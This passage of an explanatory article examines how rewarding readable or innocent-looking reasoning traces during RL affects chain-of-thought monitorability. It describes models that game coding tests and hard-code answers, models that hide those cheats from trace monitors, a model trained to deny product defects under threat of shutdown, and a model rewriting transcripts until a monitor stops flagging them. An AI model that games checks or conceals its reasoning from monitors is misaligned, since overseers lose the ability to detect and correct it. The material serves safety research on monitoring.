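Training on instructions with checkable conditions, such as a required format, also helped. After 600 steps on other kinds of data, 600 steps of this training raised the best monitorability score to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for a smaller model. Without any instruction data, the best scores were 0.54 and 0.42. The comparison somewhat favours the combined schedule, which ran for 1,200 steps instead of 800. The gains in that study did not come from a closer link between trace and answer, so this training seems to work differently from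 tasks that need written steps.

### How large a readability bonus would have to be

A developer who wants short traces might keep a length penalty and add a bonus for readability. The covariance rule gives a rough estimate of the size needed. Plain traces spread if they earn more on average than terse ones, which requires

bonus × difference in readability grade > average reward of terse traces − average reward of plain traces

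The grade runs from 0 to 1, and the rewards on the right include the length penalty but not the bonus. In the earlier example with eight traces and a length penalty of 0.1, a bonus above 0.1 would be enough if the grader made no mistakes.

The penalty used on Qwen3-4B gives a more realistic case. The table assumes that terse traces are one standard deviation shorter than average and plain traces one standard deviation longer, so a right answer earns 0.89 with a terse trace and 0.71 with a plain one. The imperfect grader accepts 90% of plain traces and 30% of terse ones as readable, a difference of 0.6.

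| Accuracy, terse / plain | Bonus needed with a perfect grader | Bonus needed with the imperfect grader |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 60% / 60% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 60% / 70% | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 60% / 76% | none | none |

Easy problems need the largest bonus, because plain writing can't improve accuracy on them and every attempt is subject to the length penalty. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so a bonus that is large enough on average may still be too small for the easiest problems. The bonuses in the table would only make selection neutral, and readability would still drift, so a developer would need somewhat larger ones.

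All these bonuses are small compared with the reward for a right answer. Yu and colleagues used far larger weights of 1.0, but their experiments had no length penalty to offset. Longer traces tended to score higher on both measures in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, so either bonus would probably undo some of the token savings from a length penalty.

Weakening the penalty may be simpler than adding a bonus, because it needs no grader. Reducing the strength of the Qwen3-4B penalty from 0.4 to 0.1 would lower the first figure in the table from 0.18 to about 0.05.

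The calculation assumes that a trace can be plain and still short enough for the length penalty. In the coin-flip experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues, a length penalty forced the model into abbreviations so ambiguous that a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking. No trace could be both clear and short enough, so a readability bonus would have worked only by making the model give up the reward for brevity.

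## When does rewarding good-looking reasoning backfire?

Rewarding good-looking reasoning backfires when misbehaviour still earns reward and the model can misbehave without writing about it. Training then removes the text that reveals the misbehaviour faster than it removes the misbehaviour itself, leaving clear prose in which a reader sees no sign of a problem. A milder version can happen even when no grader sees the reasoning.

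### Selection acts on what the grader sees

Suppose a model must write programs that pass a set of tests, and it can either solve the problem or tamper with the tests. Honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, while tampering always works. A monitor reads the trace, and any attempt it flags earns nothing. It flags 95% of cheats mentioned in the trace, 5% of those not mentioned, and no honest attempts. The average reward is therefore 0.40 for honest work, 0.05 for open cheating and 0.95 for hidden cheating.

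The table applies the idealised training step from earlier, with a step size of 0.1, to a model that at first almost never hides its cheating.

| Step | Honest | Open cheating | Hidden cheating | Share of cheats caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 50 | 87.6% | 10.1% | 2.3% | 78% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 1.4% | 28.6% | 9% |
| 150 | 13.5% | below 0.1% | 86.4% | 5% |

At step 50, the monitor seems to have worked, because cheating has fallen from 40% to about 12%. But by step 150, the model cheats far more than it did at the start. A developer who saw only the monitor's reports would think the model had improved, since the share of attempts flagged falls from 38% to about 4%. Without the monitor in the reward, cheating would exceed 99% by step 100, but the model would still hide only one cheat in 400.

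Hidden cheating spreads here because it gets more reward than honest work. Honest work would get more reward if it succeeded more than 95% of the time, or if the cheat were so complicated that the model had to write down a plan.

Rewarding good-looking reasoning can reinforce even a few traces that happen to leave out the cheat, without the model ever deciding to hide anything. OpenAI found that current reasoning models struggle to control their traces even when told that someone is monitoring them. This is reassuring about deliberate concealment, but selection can work without the model controlling its traces.

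### OpenAI's coding experiment

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, observed this pattern in an OpenAI model. They already knew that traces helped catch cheating. During training, the company's most advanced model at the time had found ways to pass coding tests in nearly every environment without doing the work, either by exiting before all the tests had run or by raising an exception that skipped them. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60% of these cheats, while one that also read the trace caught 95%.

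The experiment used a less advanced model, which could edit the tests despite instructions not to. The team counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the originals. When the reward depended only on passing, the model cheated more and more, but openly. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the trace caught almost every case.

The team then trained the model with a reward that also required the trace not to trigger the monitor. This version wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less. But it still cheated fairly often, and the share of cheats the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In a typical trace, the model considers a few fixes and plans to double-check some functions, then edits a test so that it passes trivially.

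Editing a test takes little planning, and this monitor had no access to the model's actions, which would have revealed the cheat. Baker and colleagues expect complex cheats to be harder to hide, though they also expect models to get better at hiding them.

They also tried using the monitor as a filter on trained models, retrying each problem up to 32 times until the monitor accepted a trace. For the first quarter of training, the version trained against the monitor did better even with the filter. After that, cheats quickly became more common among its accepted solutions but stayed rare among the ordinary model's. By the middle of training, however, the ordinary model often failed to produce an acceptable attempt in 32 tries.

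Ideally, a developer would stop training just before concealment spreads. The team could identify that point only because they could restore the original tests, and most kinds of misbehaviour have no such check.

### Clear text that misleads

Legibility scores may not reveal the problem. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained small Qwen models on three tasks with loopholes. In the first, the model wrote a Python program that had to pass two visible tests, so it could hard-code the two answers. In the second, the checker for difficult mathematics problems accepted any negative number. In the third, the model translated theorems into the proof language Lean and earned the reward if its statement compiled, even an empty one.

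They compared a reward for the task alone with one that also favoured traces a monitor judged honest. Adding the monitor made traces more misleading on all three tasks. On the Python problems, cheating declined for about 400 steps, then returned once the model had learned to evade the monitor.

A third version added the bonus described in the last section, which rewards traces that help predict the model's own output. An outside model then graded the coverage (completeness) of the final traces from 0 to 4.

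| Reward | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and prediction bonus | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was above 3.9 out of 4 in every case, so it did not distinguish the misleading traces from the others. Coverage was not much better at this. On Python and mathematics, adding the monitor to the reward raised the coverage grade but made the monitor less accurate, as the traces came to look more like complete solutions but became a worse guide to what the model would do.

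With the prediction bonus, the monitor stayed accurate. The model stopped cheating on the Python problems and never started cheating on the mathematics. It cheated less on the Lean task but didn't stop.

### Pressure on a trace that no grader reads

On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy also fell sharply when the reward depended only on the task and not on the monitor. The models wrote plausible working, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole. This looks more like relaxed selection than concealment. If any negative number earns the reward, training no longer favors working that leads to the answer.

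Training a model's outputs to look good can also change its traces because both depend on the same weights, an effect that earlier sections compared to pleiotropy. Developers train replies to be polite and to comply with usage policies, and Baker and colleagues warn that these habits could spread to the trace. Anwar and colleagues, in later work on repairing traces, cite research in which supervising only outputs led to concealment that carried over to unfamiliar tasks.

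Traces can also change when the grader never sees them, because they influence the output that follows. Suppose a grader reads only the final reply and marks it down for mentioning shortcuts. It accepts 70% of replies that follow a trace openly planning to skip a slow check and 90% of replies that follow a trace that never mentions the check, although the model skips it in both cases. If the two kinds of trace are equally common, the covariance between not mentioning the check and reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05. At a step size of 0.1, the share of traces that don't mention the check rises by half a percentage point in one step.

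The same process is useful when changing the trace improves the model's behaviour. If planning to run the check makes the model run it, rewarding the result should make such plans more common. The process does harm when it improves the wording of the reply without improving the behaviour.

A KL penalty may add to the pressure. In the two runs by Golechha and colleagues mentioned earlier, both models learned to exploit loopholes that their instructions explicitly prohibited, but only the one trained with a KL penalty produced unfaithful traces. If the starting model would admit to such a cheat in one trace in a million, then with a penalty weight of 0.04, making the admission routine would reduce the objective by about 0.04 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.55, more than half the reward for a right answer. Leaving the admission out would avoid that part of the penalty. Two runs are too few to rule out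 chance, but they suggest a risk in using a KL penalty to preserve readable text, because the penalty also preserves the innocent tone the model had before it learned to cheat.

Traces can become less revealing without any reward. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which GPT-OSS-120B learned from invented documents to hide product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor detected concealment. None contained an example of disguised reasoning. The trained model denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant cases, and a monitor reading the trace caught only 39.5% of those denials. Like the Mythos 5 agents, which disguised their vocabulary, this model wrote less openly after learning that a monitor might be reading.

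### Anthropic's accidental exposures

Anthropic avoids training against its models' reasoning traces, but its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to office work, tasks done through a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

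According to Redwood Research, a separate, earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Similar errors affected a small fraction of Mythos 5's episodes.

Letting the grader see the reasoning trace affects training only if it changes the reward. A program that runs tests will give the same score whatever the trace contains. But in some of the Mythos Preview episodes, the reward came from preference models, which score text on how good it seems, so a better-looking trace could have received a higher reward.

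Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the final model, but considers it plausible that the error made the model somewhat better at reasoning out of sight or keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, a test where models try to complete a side task without a monitor noticing, success in attempts with long traces rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the increase may have had nothing to do with the error.

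In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model performed no worse. This is good evidence that the model wasn't using a private code on those problems. We can't learn much about concealment from this test, because a paraphrase also lacks whatever the original reasoning left out.

Redwood focused its criticism more on Anthropic's processes than on the damage to this particular model. It argued that Anthropic should have reworked those processes after the first error, and that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of the inputs contained a trace, the chance of missing all of them would be about one in 4,000. The same inspection would have had only a 1% chance of finding an error that affected 0.01% of samples. Redwood also proposed an automated test that alters only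 the trace and checks whether the reward changes.

Redwood estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken a few hours of work, and that building a fairly reliable system to prevent it would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It admits that it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic. It acknowledges that Anthropic did not rely much on readable traces in its safety case, and praises the company for disclosing the errors. It worries most that similar mistakes will become more likely and more dangerous as companies hand more of their development work to AI systems.

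Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, and he suspects the accidents are not the main reason. He thinks Claude models don't distinguish strongly between the trace and the reply, and that they sometimes reason in the reply, where training acts on that reasoning directly. Anthropic describes a similar risk for Mythos Preview. If Greenblatt is right, fixing the reward code would remove only a small part of the pressure.

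### How much pressure is too much?

OpenAI accidentally graded reasoning traces during training, which raised the question of how much grading a model can undergo before its traces become less informative. The company found no clear harm. Seeing the traces did not measurably change the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found this evidence reassuring but incomplete. Its author wrote that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused him.

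The remaining concern is rare admissions. In the review's hypothetical case, a model mentions a goal of gaining power in one of every 1,000 traces, and the grader lowers the reward only for those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader was used in about 1.5% of episodes, so the penalty would affect around 15 episodes in a million, too few to shift an average score.

The idealised training step gives a rough estimate of how fast such admissions could disappear. If each graded admission loses a full point of reward and the step size is again 0.1, the odds of an admission fall by a factor of about exp(0.1 × 0.015) per step. They halve roughly every 460 steps, however rare admissions were initially. The real decline would probably take longer, because ordinary policy gradients change rare behaviour more slowly. Still, the calculation shows why a stable average is weak evidence about a rare and important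 kind of sentence.

OpenAI also deliberately applied pressure to traces in several experiments, nearly all with more graded samples than in the accidents. Those amounts weren't enough to change the properties it studied, such as how confident the trace sounded. Redwood accepts this but argues that other properties, such as admissions of bad intent, could change at a different speed. It estimated about a 3% chance that the accident had taught the models to suppress such admissions.

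An Anthropic test suggests that repeated attempts make cheating easier to hide from a monitor. The company took transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. With a single rewrite, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but every cheat still registered as a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 rewrites and could see the monitor's reasoning, about 40% of the cheats no longer registered as severe. Reinforcement learning doesn't show a model the monitor's reasoning, but it gives the model far more than 50 attempts.

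### Drift or concealment

Developers risk drift if they leave traces alone and concealment if they shape them. Baker and colleagues favour leaving traces unrestricted, even if the resulting models are slightly less capable or more expensive to run. For traces that users will see, they suggest having a separate model write a summary, so that the original doesn't have to be presentable.

The safest way to shape a trace is to use what Kaufmann and colleagues call an orthogonal reward, such as DeepSeek's language reward. A penalty for admitting bad intentions isn't orthogonal, because any trace that describes a real plan to cheat is penalized.

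Rewards that tie the trace to the answer, including those for causal importance and sufficiency, also avoid part of the problem, because an innocent-looking trace earns little if it doesn't help predict the output. In the earlier of their two papers, Anwar and colleagues show why the protection is incomplete. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output, and Y whatever the monitor is looking for, such as cheating. The information that a trace provides about the output has two parts:

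I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first term on the right is information about cheating, and the second is information about everything else in the output. Only the first helps the monitor. Reading the trace can improve even an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)). But the prediction bonus rewards the sum of the two terms, so a model can earn it through the second alone, for instance by naming a program's variables in advance without mentioning that the answers are hard-coded.

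A model could also try to earn the bonus by copying its answer into the trace. To test this, they told GPT-OSS-120B how the bonus worked and how to exploit it. The share of traces that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 26%, but the estimated information barely changed. Copying earns little of the bonus when other traces for the same problem predict the same answer.

The bonus can also repair some of the damage. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to evade a monitor on Python problems, then trained it further with the bonus and a limit on how far the meaning of a given trace could change.

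| Model | Cheats | Correct programs | Share of cheats caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After repair | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Rewarded for longer traces instead | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Longer traces explain little of the improvement, since the last two models wrote about the same amount. Much of the gain came from the model switching to traces that led it to write correct programs. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. The same method worked better on the customer-service model that hid product defects, where denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained.

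Developers can also remove the reward for misbehaving. After early versions of Mythos Preview took reckless steps to finish difficult tasks, Anthropic added training environments that penalised this behaviour and gave no reward for finishing the task. In the invented example at the start of this section, hidden cheating spread because it passed the tests. If passing them earned nothing, training would not reinforce cheating, open or hidden. This can work only in some environments, because a model also has to learn to finish its tasks.
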